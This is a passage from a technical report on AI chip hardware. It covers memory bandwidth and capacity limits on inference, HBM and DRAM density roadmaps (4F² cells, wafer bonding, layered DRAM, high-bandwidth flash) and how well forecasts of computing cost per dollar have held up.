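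Real systems fall well short of these ceilings. When Epoch AI fitted a similar model to 111 measured runs, it found that chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also reflects the time chips spend communicating with each other.

Measurements also show the trade-off between total output and speed per user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports benchmark results from the MLCommons consortium for Nvidia's new Rubin systems. With five requests at a time, each user received 161 tokens per second. With 1,536, total output was 61 times as high, but each user received only 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

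### When memory is full

The roofline rule has no term for memory capacity. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, point out that a chip can run below both its compute and bandwidth limits because its memory has no room for more users. They expect this to matter most for AI agents, whose context grows over many rounds of actions. A coding agent's context can reach 300,000 tokens, and sometimes more than a million. At 300,000 tokens, a Blackwell Ultra running a model with Llama 3 70B's cache would have room for four users.

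An operator who runs out of memory can delete a user's cache and recompute it when the user returns, so a memory shortage also uses up computing capacity. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius measured this by running 512 simultaneous coding sessions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a server with eight B300 chips, for eight hours per configuration. With only HBM to hold the caches, 60 percent of the prefill work repeated work from earlier in the same session. According to Nexithon Technologies, keeping old caches on shared flash drives raised output 3.7-fold on the same chips. That gain is larger than most new chips deliver. WEKA sells such storage and had an interest in the result, but the mechanism is plausible.

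### How model design changes the balance

Developers have changed their models in ways that affect memory, and two of the main changes have opposite effects. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses both.

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion per token. This saves arithmetic, but when a system serves many users, their tokens together use nearly all of the groups. The chips must therefore read about 500 gigabytes of weights (at 4 bits each) at every step, while doing about a thirtieth of the arithmetic that a conventional model of that size would need.

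The second change compresses the KV cache. Kimi K2.6 has 14 times as many weights as Llama 3 70B, but its cache takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of context, a fifth as much. In exchange, it does about four times as much arithmetic in the attention calculation during decode.

Epoch AI modelled this system on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, the Blackwell version before Blackwell Ultra. Suppose B users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 tokens back. In milliseconds, the work takes:

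| Phase | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

In decode, moving data takes longer than arithmetic for any number of users. But operators can use the idle arithmetic units to process the next users' prompts. The whole job then takes as long as the larger of the two column totals, and arithmetic becomes the limit at about 1,090 users per rack. (Epoch AI's figure is about 870, because its sum uses 0.5 for decode arithmetic instead of the 0.3 it derived.) With prompts of 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI estimates that arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users, because the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length.

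Whether memory is the bottleneck depends on the work. An agent that rereads a long stored context to write a few lines of code is limited by memory, while a service that summarises fresh documents is limited by arithmetic. Long contexts reduce throughput in both cases. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

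### Prompt reading and training

Prefill avoids the bandwidth limit because the chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together. For a 4,096-token prompt to Llama 3 70B, the chip uses each weight it loads from memory for every token. The intensity is about 8,200 operations per byte, 13 times the critical value. Training also processes tokens together, in batches of millions.

Large training runs have a different problem with moving data, which grows as developers spread a model over more chips. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes 2n³ operations and moves 3n² numbers (two matrices in and one out), so a chip does 2n/3 operations per number moved. With more chips, each one gets smaller pieces of the matrices, so n falls and the chip does proportionally fewer operations per number moved. The chips also have to exchange their results over connections much slower than HBM.

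Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, built a theoretical model of how far training runs can grow before moving data becomes a serious obstacle. They assumed that a run lasts three months, so a larger run needs more chips. Above about 10²⁸ operations, the chips begin to spend much of their time waiting for data. Above about 10³¹, the run can't finish in three months however many chips the developer adds, because each step has a minimum duration and the steps must follow one another. The first limit was about a hundred times larger than the largest run in 2024, and developers would reach it in about three years at the growth rate of the time.

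Faster HBM alone would not remove these limits, because they also come from the connections between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that much larger training runs would be possible with bigger batches, or with models that have fewer, wider layers, if such models learn equally well. Their estimated limit therefore applies mainly to current methods.

### Bandwidth and arithmetic by chip generation

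Ma and Patterson report that 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's processors became 80 times faster from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. AI does not use 64-bit arithmetic, but the 16-bit arithmetic it does use has also outpaced memory bandwidth. From the P100 of 2016 to Blackwell Ultra, 16-bit arithmetic became 118 times faster, while bandwidth rose 11-fold.

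The bandwidth of an HBM stack is the number of data lines times the speed of each line. It rose from 307 gigabytes per second in HBM2 (2016) to 2,048 in HBM4 (2026), doubling every 3.7 years, according to Ma and Patterson's figures. Lines became faster up to HBM3E, and HBM4 then doubled their number from 1,024 to 2,048. Neither change requires smaller memory cells, so the slowdown in DRAM density limits bandwidth less directly than it limits capacity.

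The table lists Nvidia's main AI chips across these generations, using the company's specifications. The last column gives the number of users a chip must serve at once before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. The calculation assumes a conventional model, ignores the KV cache, and accounts for shorter numbers also reducing the amount of data to read.

| Chip | Memory | Stacks | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Users before arithmetic is the limit |
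|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | HBM2 | 4 | 0.73 | 21 (16-bit) | 29 |
| V100 (2017) | HBM2 | 4 | 0.9 | 125 (16-bit) | 139 |
| A100 (2020) | HBM2E | 5 | 2.0 | 312 (16-bit) | 153 |
| H100 (2022) | HBM3 | 5 | 3.35 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 295 |
| GB200 (2024) | HBM3E | 8 | 8 | 10,000 (4-bit) | 312 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | HBM3E | 8 | 8 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 469 |
| Rubin (2026) | HBM4 | 8 | 16–22 | 50,000 (4-bit) | 570–760 |

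The peak for Rubin comes from Nvidia. The lower bandwidth is for eight stacks running at the HBM4 speed in Ma and Patterson's table. The higher bandwidth is Nvidia's specification, which requires faster memory.

The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has widened unevenly. The largest jump came in 2017, when Nvidia added matrix units, a gain it can't repeat. The gap hardly changed from the H100 to GB200, because Nvidia went from five memory stacks to eight. Growth in bandwidth per chip has also sped up. Epoch AI's 2023 study of hardware trends found that bandwidth doubled about every four years, but from the H100 to Rubin the doubling time was less than two years.

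Most of that improvement comes from using more memory, and more expensive memory, on each chip. For example, Blackwell Ultra has 3.6 times the H100's 80 gigabytes of HBM. It has 1.6 times as many stacks, each stack has 1.5 times as many layers, and each layer holds 1.5 times as many bits. Only the last factor can come from denser DRAM.

The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth is much wider per dollar. By Epoch AI's prices, a GB300, which is built around Blackwell Ultra, costs 5.5 times as much as a P100 did. Bandwidth per dollar therefore only about doubled in nine years, or 8 percent a year, while arithmetic performance per dollar rose 37-fold by Epoch AI's measure.

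### Total bandwidth and the Inference Performance Index

Spending on AI chips has more than made up for this shortfall so far. Epoch AI estimates, from quarterly chip shipments and each chip's bandwidth, that total bandwidth has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Total arithmetic capacity grew only about 3.4-fold a year, so the world's stock of AI chips has gained bandwidth faster than arithmetic, even though new chip designs have mostly improved arithmetic faster over the past decade. The main uncertainty in the bandwidth estimate is how many of Nvidia's shipments were H200s, which have more and faster memory than the H100, because Nvidia reports the two together.

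Epoch AI concludes that arithmetic will eventually limit how much text the world's chips can generate, because it is growing more slowly than memory bandwidth. That trend may not last, because Nvidia's Rubin again increases 4-bit arithmetic more than bandwidth, and AI companies already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers can make.

Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index to estimate how much useful work the chips can do, which neither total measures. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips by arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. The index holds the workload fixed, using long requests typical of AI agents, and models how many tokens per second each chip could deliver, in units of one GB300. It has to balance how many requests a chip handles at once, how fast each user receives tokens, and the chip's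 total output.

Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 is equivalent to about 25 H100s on this index. No single specification explains the result, since the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast as the H100's, its bandwidth is 2.4 times as high, and its memory is 3.6 times as large.

Memory capacity can explain much of it. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of HBM. A copy of Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 of those, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for users' caches. A rack of 72 GB300s also needs only one copy of the weights and has about 280 gigabytes per chip left over, 16 times as much. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores 1.9 times as high on the index as the same processor in an eight-chip server, which also indicates how much connections matter.

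The factor of 25 applies to large models with long contexts. For Llama 3.3 70B, which is small enough that memory capacity matters less, SemiAnalysis measured a gain of about four from the H100 to the B200. But a separate benchmark supports a very large gain for agents. The research firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many as Nvidia's previous generation. Each GB300 chip draws about twice as much power as an H100, so the gain per chip was probably larger than the gain per megawatt, at least in the best case that Nvidia chose to report.

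*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales to calculate that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A forecast based only on 8-bit arithmetic, which grew 2.6-fold, would have missed more than half of that growth. Much of the extra growth came from larger memories and larger groups of connected chips, which developers can buy even if transistors and memory cells get no denser.

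### Chips that rely on SRAM

About a decade ago, Groq and Cerebras set out to avoid slow external memory by filling their chips with SRAM and keeping the whole model next to the arithmetic units. Groq used many ordinary-sized chips, while Cerebras makes a single chip out of almost an entire wafer. The Cerebras WSE-3, from 2024, has a memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, more than 2,000 times that of a Blackwell Ultra. At that speed, reading the weights hardly slows decode.

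On-chip SRAM is too small to hold large language models. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B, at 70 gigabytes, would fill more than 300 of them. Cerebras's WSE-3, a single wafer-sized chip, holds 44 gigabytes, and Kimi K2.6 would need 12 of them for its weights alone, with more needed for users' context. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew the SRAM on both companies' chips, and both companies later had to add external DRAM.

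Newer manufacturing processes have done little to increase on-chip memory. Cerebras moved from TSMC's 7-nanometre process to its 5-nanometre process between 2021 and 2024, but the memory on its wafer grew only 10 percent, from 40 to 44 gigabytes. Even on N2, an 800-square-millimetre die containing only SRAM would hold 3.8 gigabytes, so storing Kimi K2.6 would require 131 such dies. At estimated N2 wafer prices, that silicon would cost $33,000 to $45,000. The same capacity in HBM4 would cost $12,000 to $22,000 at the prices TrendForce expects for 2027, even after recent increases.

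These designs have still found customers who will pay for fast answers. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI, and that Nvidia took over Groq's technology and much of its team in a $20 billion deal.

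## What could make density grow faster again?

Stacking logic transistors in pairs could roughly double logic density in a single step, and using a smaller DRAM cell with its control circuits on a separate wafer could do the same for memory. Samsung may begin making the smaller DRAM cell around 2028, but TSMC's plans to the end of 2029 don't include stacked transistors. Manufacturers can make most such changes only once, and several of them fit more bits into each square millimetre without lowering the cost per bit.

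### Nanosheets and backside power

TSMC, Samsung and Intel already use nanosheet transistors, which can shut off the current through a shorter channel than fin transistors could. LaPedus writes that fin transistors had reached their physical limit after the 3-nanometre nodes, so chipmakers had little choice but to switch. But TSMC's switch to nanosheets at N2 came with only a 1.2-fold gain in logic density, so density kept growing slowly instead of returning to its earlier pace.

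Backside power is also in production, on Intel's 18A. Power wires normally share the layers above the transistors with the wires that carry signals. Moving the power wires to the back of the wafer leaves more room in front, which allows shorter cells. The front wires can also be further apart, as they are on 18A. TSMC expects its own version, A16, to add at most 10 percent to chip density. The manufacturer has to grind away most of the wafer to reach the transistors from behind, which removes silicon that used to spread their heat. Later nodes won't get the same gain, because the power wires can move only once.

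### High-NA lithography

The finest lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depend on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light its optics collect:

Smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is 2k times the light's wavelength divided by the machine's numerical aperture, where k depends on the process and is currently about 0.28 at best. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so today's machines, with an aperture of 0.33, can print lines about 23 nanometres apart. High-NA machines have an aperture of 0.55 and can print lines about 14 nanometres apart. If every dimension of a chip shrank in the same proportion, density would rise 2.8-fold.

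Logic will gain far less, because its gates are 45 to 50 nanometres apart, about twice the smallest spacing that today's machines can print. A gate, its insulation and the contacts on either side have to fit into that distance, and sharper printing doesn't make them work at smaller sizes. The new machines would mainly help with the finest wires, which manufacturers can also print in several passes with today's machines, so High-NA may save steps more than it adds density.

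High-NA lithography has a drawback for AI chips. Each exposure covers 429 square millimetres, half the usual area, so a die as large as Nvidia's needs two exposures that line up exactly. Intel has said it will use High-NA machines for 14A, its next major node, while TSMC plans to do without them through 2029.

### Transistors stacked in pairs

Logic circuits pair n-type transistors with p-type ones, and today the two types sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one type on top of the other. In June 2026 Samsung presented the smallest CFET so far, with gates 42 nanometres apart. *삼성전자, 세계 최소 수준 42nm 3D 적층 트랜지스터 구현* (권, 2026) reports that the structure doubles density. The VLSI Symposium chose the work as its best paper, and *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits* (Wang, 2026) describes it as a research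 milestone.

A true doubling of logic density would equal almost four nodes of progress at the recent rate of 1.2-fold each, or about ten years. Real circuits will probably gain less, because a logic cell also needs room for the wires that cross it, and in a stacked cell some of those wires have to get past the upper transistor to reach the lower one. Even if logic density doubled, a chip with TSMC's standard mixture, which is half logic, would shrink by only a quarter and become 1.33 times denser, unless its SRAM shrank too.

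Manufacturing is the main obstacle to CFETs. The upper transistors have to be built without heat that would damage the lower ones, and a fault in either ruins the pair. Two layers of switching transistors also give off more heat per square millimetre than one. A gate pitch of 42 nanometres is narrower than those of current nodes, which shows that the structure can be small enough for a product, but not that it can be made with good yield. CFETs will probably reach AI chips in the 2030s, since TSMC's plans to 2029 don't include them.

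### SRAM in stacked transistors and on stacked dies

Stacked transistors would help an SRAM cell less than a typical logic gate, because the cell has four n-type transistors and only two p-type. Placing the two p-type transistors under two of the n-type ones would leave four positions on the surface instead of six. By that count, the cell would shrink by a third, raising density 1.5-fold.

Stacking might shrink the cell further because it also removes the gap between the two types of transistor, which limits how short the cell can be today. But the wires that cross-connect the two inverters would have to run between levels in a smaller space. Stacking also does not reduce the random differences between transistors, so the cell would still need a voltage safety margin. Cells with equal numbers of both types would benefit most, which could favour designs like MediaTek's ten-transistor cell.

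AMD stacks dies to add SRAM without shrinking it. Since 2022 the company has sold processors with 3D V-Cache, a separate cache die bonded to the processor die. The first desktop version added 64 megabytes of cache to the 32 already on the processor. The cache die sat on top and trapped heat, which forced AMD to lower clock speeds, so in 2024 the company moved it underneath.

Stacking doesn't shrink the SRAM cell, but it can make cache cheaper because the cache die doesn't have to use the newest node. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell is the same size on N5 and N2, and an N5 wafer costs much less. At Epoch AI's 2024–2025 wafer price, the silicon for a gigabyte of SRAM costs about $60 on N5, compared with $65 to $89 on N2. Moving cache from an N2 processor to an N5 die would therefore save 8 to 33 percent of that silicon cost, before the cost of bonding. Only bonding and heat limit this approach, and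 AMD's products show that both are manageable for cache of this size.

### The 4F² cell

The transistor in today's 6F² DRAM cell lies flat and needs space beside the capacitor for its connection to the bitline. In a 4F² cell the transistor stands upright, with the bitline underneath, the wordline wrapped around its middle, and the capacitor on top. Lines of width F with gaps of width F repeat every 2F, so the smallest possible cell where two lines cross is 2F × 2F. That is two thirds the area of a 6F² cell, so 50 percent more cells fit in the same space. Patel and colleagues point out that no two-dimensional layout can be smaller, so after this step manufacturers would again have to shrink F.

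Micron rejected the 4F² cell in October 2026 after studying it for more than 20 years. According to *长鑫押注4F²，美光不跟* (郑, 2026), its chief technology officer, Scott DeBoer, argues that the spacing of the capacitors determines how many bits fit on a chip, whatever lies beneath them. The capacitors are tall pillars that must be a minimum distance apart so that they don't lean on or disturb each other. Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM after two decades* adds that the company sees higher costs and no meaningful density advantage.

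The dimensions of Samsung's 1b chip support DeBoer. Its bitlines are 37.6 nanometres apart and its wordlines 32.6. Capacitors packed in a honeycomb 37.6 nanometres apart form rows 37.6 × √3 ÷ 2 = 32.6 nanometres apart, the same as the wordline spacing. The cell is therefore as small as capacitors at that spacing allow, and a smaller transistor underneath would not by itself save any area. With F at 12.5 nanometres, a 4F² transistor would need only about half the area of the present cell. To shrink the cell to that size, Samsung would have to place the capacitors 27 nanometres apart, and the insulator inside each hole would take up 12 of those nanometres.

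A company with older equipment has more to gain from a 4F² cell. Export controls keep CXMT, the Chinese manufacturer, from buying extreme ultraviolet machines. Its recent process is at about 16 nanometres, according to Nam (2026) in *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance*. With F at 16 nanometres, an ideal 6F² cell covers 1,536 square nanometres and an ideal 4F² cell covers 1,024, less than the 1,226 of Samsung's 1b cell. The 4F² cell's capacitors would be about 34 nanometres apart, only a little closer together than Samsung's. CXMT could therefore come close to its rivals' density without extreme ultraviolet machines, although real cells are usually larger than the ideal.

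### Control circuits on a second wafer

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron disagree about 4F² but all plan to use wafer bonding. They would make the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits, or periphery, on another, then join the two face to face. Cells fill only about half of a DRAM chip today, so moving the periphery above or below them frees a lot of space. Jung and colleagues estimate that combining bonding with a 4F² cell would double density.

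Bonding could also ease the capacitor problem. Shorter bitlines can make up for a smaller capacitor. They need more sense amplifiers, but on a second wafer these no longer take space from the cells. In the earlier example, halving a 6.5-femtofarad capacitor cut the signal from 98 to 54 millivolts. If the manufacturer also halves the bitline's capacitance from 30 femtofarads to 15, the signal is 0.55 × 3.25 ÷ 18.25, or 98 millivolts again. This gives Samsung a possible answer to DeBoer, because capacitors that hold less charge can be narrower. *'4F²' 두고 갈라진 한·미·중 D램 삼국지… 정공법이냐 우회로냐* (이, 2026) reports that Samsung hopes to overcome the capacitor limit by combining bonding with upright transistors, and is studying a channel material that leaks less than silicon.

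The four companies have got this far:

| Maker | Latest step | 4F² production | DRAM in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Working 4F² die, reported in April 2026 | About 2028, unofficial | 2029–2030, unofficial |
| SK hynix | 4F² design in its 2025 roadmap | No date | No date |
| Micron | 1δ node, still 6F², due in the second half of 2027 | Not planned | On the roadmap, no year |
| CXMT | 4F² server memory, samples due by the end of 2026 | Depends on customers' tests | – |

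A working die means that at least one chip on a wafer functioned, which is far from a good yield. The Component Club's *Samsung Breaks the 10nm DRAM Barrier* gives F for Samsung's new 10a process as 9.5 to 9.7 nanometres. An ideal 4F² cell of that size would be less than half as large as an ideal 6F² cell on the current 1c node. But EconoTimes' *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options* cites a source close to Samsung as saying the company had not decided which products would use the design.

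*Samsung, SK Hynix diverge on cell design for sub-10nm DRAM in 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that SK hynix is also preparing DRAM below 10 nanometres for 2028, with a different cell structure from Samsung's. CXMT is closest to selling a 4F² product, but the company has not given its speed or capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company’s first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5*. Nobody can calculate the product's density without a capacity and a chip size.

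Micron's next node, 1δ, stores a little over 20 percent more bits per area than 1γ, according to 郑. If the two nodes are two years apart, density would double every six to eight years, no faster than the recent trend. Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM* reports that Micron plans to introduce wafer bonding one node later, at 1ε, and High-NA lithography after that. High-NA may help DRAM more than logic, since DRAM consists mostly of regular, very fine lines and holes.

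### DRAM in layers

Monolithic 3D DRAM would have many layers of cells on one wafer, as flash does, with the capacitors lying on their sides. HBM instead stacks chips that have each gone through the whole manufacturing process. Samsung also uses the label "3D" for its upright transistors. Patel and colleagues call that label a bit misleading because those chips still have a single layer of cells.

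Based on Jung and colleagues' figures, a layered chip would need about 60 layers to double the 1b node's density, and today's five-layer prototypes reach only a sixth of that node's density. Once the process works, however, manufacturers could keep raising density by adding layers, as flash makers have done for years. No other route to denser DRAM offers such repeated gains.

Published dates of around 2030 for layered DRAM look early. According to The Component Club, Samsung would follow its 10a generation with 10b and 10c before introducing layers with 10d. DRAM nodes have recently arrived about every two years, so if 10a starts in 2028, 10d would follow around 2034 unless Samsung skips some of them. According to 이 (2026), in *마이크론 “4F² D램은 신화일 뿐” 공식 포기… '3D D램·웨이퍼 본딩' 집중 승부수*, Micron places layered DRAM between its 1ζ and 1η nodes. Those are two and three nodes after 1δ, so the same pace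 would put layered DRAM between 2031 and 2033.

### Bits per area and bits per dollar

The cost per bit or per transistor falls only if the product of density and yield rises by a larger factor than the cost of the finished silicon. HBM is the clearest example of higher density that doesn't lower the cost per bit, because the manufacturer pays for every chip in the stack and for stacking them.

Wafer bonding could raise or lower the cost per bit. Suppose that bonding and a 4F² cell double density and raise the cost of the silicon by 60 percent. Cost per bit then falls by 20 percent. But Semiconductor Engineering points out that a manufacturer who bonds whole wafers can't first pick out the good chips, so a faulty chip on one wafer spoils a good one on the other. If that lowers the yield by a tenth, the saving shrinks to 11 percent. If the silicon costs twice as much, there is no saving even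 without the loss of yield.

Layers can lower the cost per bit because many of them share the same etching and printing steps. Suppose, again for illustration, that the first steps cost as much as an ordinary DRAM wafer and each layer adds 2 percent of that cost. A 30-layer chip would match today's density but cost 60 percent more per bit, and the cost per bit would fall to today's level only at 75 layers. If each layer added more than 3.3 percent, layered DRAM would never become cheaper. Layered flash took two to three generations to become economical, according to an estimate from the research firm Futurum Group cited by EconoTimes. A comparable delay would put cheaper layered DRAM in the second half of the 2030s.

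### High-bandwidth flash

AI companies could also move some data out of DRAM. High-bandwidth flash (HBF), which SanDisk proposed and SK hynix is helping to develop, stacks flash chips in the way HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson give rough figures for a comparison:

| | HBF stack | HBM4 stack | DDR5 module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB | 64 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s (reading) | 1,638 GB/s | 51 GB/s |
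| Power | under 80 W | 40 W | 12 W |
| Delay before a read | thousands of ns | 10–100 ns | 10–100 ns |
| Bytes per read | 4,096 | 32 | 64 |
| Tolerance for writes | low | high | high |

One HBF stack could hold all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's weights, which would fill 11 of the HBM4 stacks. The weights don't change while the model runs, so wear is not a problem, and the chip can request most of them early enough to hide the delay. But reading all the weights from one stack takes 0.3 seconds, which would limit each user in a large batch to about three tokens per second. HBF therefore adds capacity without increasing the bandwidth of each stack.

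The KV cache is a poor fit for flash because the model writes to it with every token. A Blackwell Ultra serving Llama 3 70B at 9,000 tokens per second writes about 1.5 gigabytes of cache per second. If each flash cell survives 3,000 writes, a typical order of magnitude for dense flash, this would wear out a 512-gigabyte stack in about 12 days. Ma and Patterson conclude that HBF can hold weights and slowly changing material, such as a code database, but that every system will still need DRAM. They give no date for a product.

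### Processors stacked with memory

Stacking can also shorten the path between memory and processors, which raises bandwidth or saves power but doesn't make the memory denser. According to Ma and Patterson, small processors inside the DRAM chip get 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, while processors on a separate chip directly above or below the memory get 2 to 5 times.

Ma and Patterson still prefer to keep logic and memory on separate chips in data centres. Logic made in a DRAM process is slow and takes space from the memory cells. It also forces developers to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data. Llama 3 70B would need at least 1,100 such pieces. Processors on separate chips can work with pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes, so five would be enough.

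The simplest version puts arithmetic units into the base chip of an HBM stack. Bandwidth stays the same, but moving the data takes a half to a third of the power. A custom design with more vertical connections could raise bandwidth too. Micron plans three generations of such memory between 2028 and 2030. It calls the memory vHBM and places it directly on the processor.

Heat is the main obstacle to stacking memory on a processor, because a stack has less surface to cool than the same chips side by side, and DRAM loses its charge faster when it is hot. Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400 watts, far more than designers would want to put under memory. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a lower clock speed and voltage, which would slow decode only slightly because most of the arithmetic units are idle during it. Such a chip would be poorly suited to training and processing prompts.

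Jung and colleagues propose combining several of these ideas. Their design bonds 4F² cells to a wafer of control circuits and puts small processors on that wafer and on the base chip. They estimate that it would average 4.5 times the throughput of an ordinary AI processor. Nobody makes the memory it needs yet, so the estimate depends on a model of that memory as well as on the design.

### Earlier replacements for DRAM

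New memory technologies have a poor record against DRAM. In 2015, Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a memory that stored bits as electrical resistance where wires crossed, without a transistor for each cell. It was denser than DRAM and kept its data without power, but it was slower and wore out. Jim Handy of Objective Analysis told Semiconductor Engineering that it could "put a dent in" DRAM sales. Demand stayed too low to pay for the factories. Micron left the business in 2021, and Intel left in 2022.

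The start-up Nantero tried making memory cells from carbon nanotubes. A voltage pulled the tubes together so that they conducted, and an opposite voltage separated them. Nantero claimed that the cells switched in 5 nanoseconds and might reach 16 times the density of DRAM. It had tested cells for 10¹³ writes. A cell would take about 300 years to reach that number at 1,000 writes a second, but less than six days if a program rewrote it every 50 nanoseconds. Nantero's one licensee, Fujitsu, wanted the memory for permanent storage, and it never became a substitute for DRAM.

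Both candidates had to match DRAM, which has fast reads and writes, practically unlimited endurance and a very low cost, and which manufacturers had spent decades learning to make in huge volumes. Handy thought the industry would switch only if DRAM could not be shrunk further and one or two large customers bought enough of the replacement to bring down its cost. AI companies could now be those customers, so past failures are weaker evidence against a replacement than they would have been ten years ago. But predictions that DRAM was about to reach its limit have also failed. For example, an industry roadmap once put the limit at 90 nanometres, and F is now below 12 nanometres.

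The latest candidate is Z2RAM, a memory cell without a capacitor from Nagare Labs, a start-up backed by the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger. *Gelsinger-backed Nagare Labs’ capacitorless Z2RAM promises SRAM speed with DRAM density* (Downing, 2026) reports that the founders have raised the time a cell holds its data at 85°C from 0.1 seconds to more than 300. A DRAM chip refreshes its cells every 32 to 64 milliseconds to protect the weakest of billions, and a result from a laboratory cell doesn't show how long the weakest cells in a Z2RAM chip would hold their data. Most of the company's other figures are projections. Intel took about four years after announcing 3D XPoint to sell it as memory modules, even with a finished technology and its own processors to pair it with. A start-up at this stage is therefore unlikely to affect memory supply before 2030.

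## How well have forecasts of computing cost anticipated the slowdown?

Forecasts made between 2020 and 2022 came fairly close to the actual growth in AI chips' performance per dollar, but partly because of factors they did not include. Most assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much computing every two to two and a half years. In 16-bit arithmetic, that doubling has taken three to four years since 2020, but matrix units tuned for shorter numbers made up much of the difference. The main forecasts also left out memory, which now accounts for most of an AI chip's component cost.

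### Extending a trend

The commonest method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of past performance per dollar and continue it:

log₁₀(operations per second per dollar) = a + b × year

The doubling time is 0.301 ÷ b, because 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. The formula has no term for transistors. It works as long as Moore's law continues or designers find other gains of the same size, and a forecaster can't tell from the line which of the two is happening.

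The measured growth rate depends heavily on the years chosen. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. At the rate of the last six to eight of those years, a tenfold gain would take 10 to 16 years, and a doubling three to five.

In 2022, Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used in machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a much wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI recommended about 2.5 years, because the faster rate might only reflect AI researchers starting to buy better chips. It found no significant difference in the doubling time for 16-bit performance on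 91 GPUs, and used the 32-bit results because it had more data for them.

One of the study's authors later wrote that the result was technically accurate but might have misled readers who didn't know the field. The study counted only 32-bit operations, which the authors knew left out matrix units and lower-precision numbers. The study had convinced this author that computing was growing more slowly than people thought, but the author now believes effective growth is probably faster than Moore's law.

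People still extrapolate from past trends. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Epoch AI's figure of a 30 percent yearly gain in performance per dollar and argues that this growth will probably continue. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask when regenerating an AI image will become cheaper than storing it. They assume that the price of 16-bit computing will keep falling 30 percent a year until 2045, and conclude that storage will stay cheaper until around 2040.

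The fitted fall of 30 percent a year is fragile. In the same price data, Nvidia's V100 of 2017 is listed at $92 per trillion operations per second and the B200 of 2024 at about $18, a fall of 21 percent a year. The fitted rate is faster probably because the data also include the P100, which had no matrix units, so the line treats their arrival in 2017 as part of a steady trend. Over 20 years, computing becomes 1,250 times cheaper at 30 percent a year, but only about 110 times cheaper at 21 percent.

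### The record in different number formats

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) contains the longest record at a nominally fixed number format. It covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, with prices for about two thirds of them. Performance per dollar grew 41 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.0 years, and 31 percent a year in 32-bit, doubling every 2.5 years.

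Most of the period these figures cover had passed before Epoch AI's 2022 study appeared, so they do little to confirm it. The number formats also aren't fully consistent over time. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use their 32-bit speed for those years, and the switch to 16-bit adds a one-time doubling. Removing it would lower the 16-bit growth rate to roughly 35 percent a year. Epoch AI also notes that the "32-bit" format of Nvidia's matrix units has only 19 bits.

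Comparing individual chips is a stricter test. The table uses Epoch AI's purchase prices in constant dollars, except for the V100-to-B200 row, which uses prices from Zheng and colleagues.

| Measure of performance | Chips compared | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, without matrix units | P100 (2016) to H100 (2023 price) | 1.5× | over 10 years |
| 16-bit | P100 (2016) to GB300 (2025) | 21× | 2.0 years |
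| 16-bit | V100 (2017) to B200 (2024) | 5.2× | 3.0 years |
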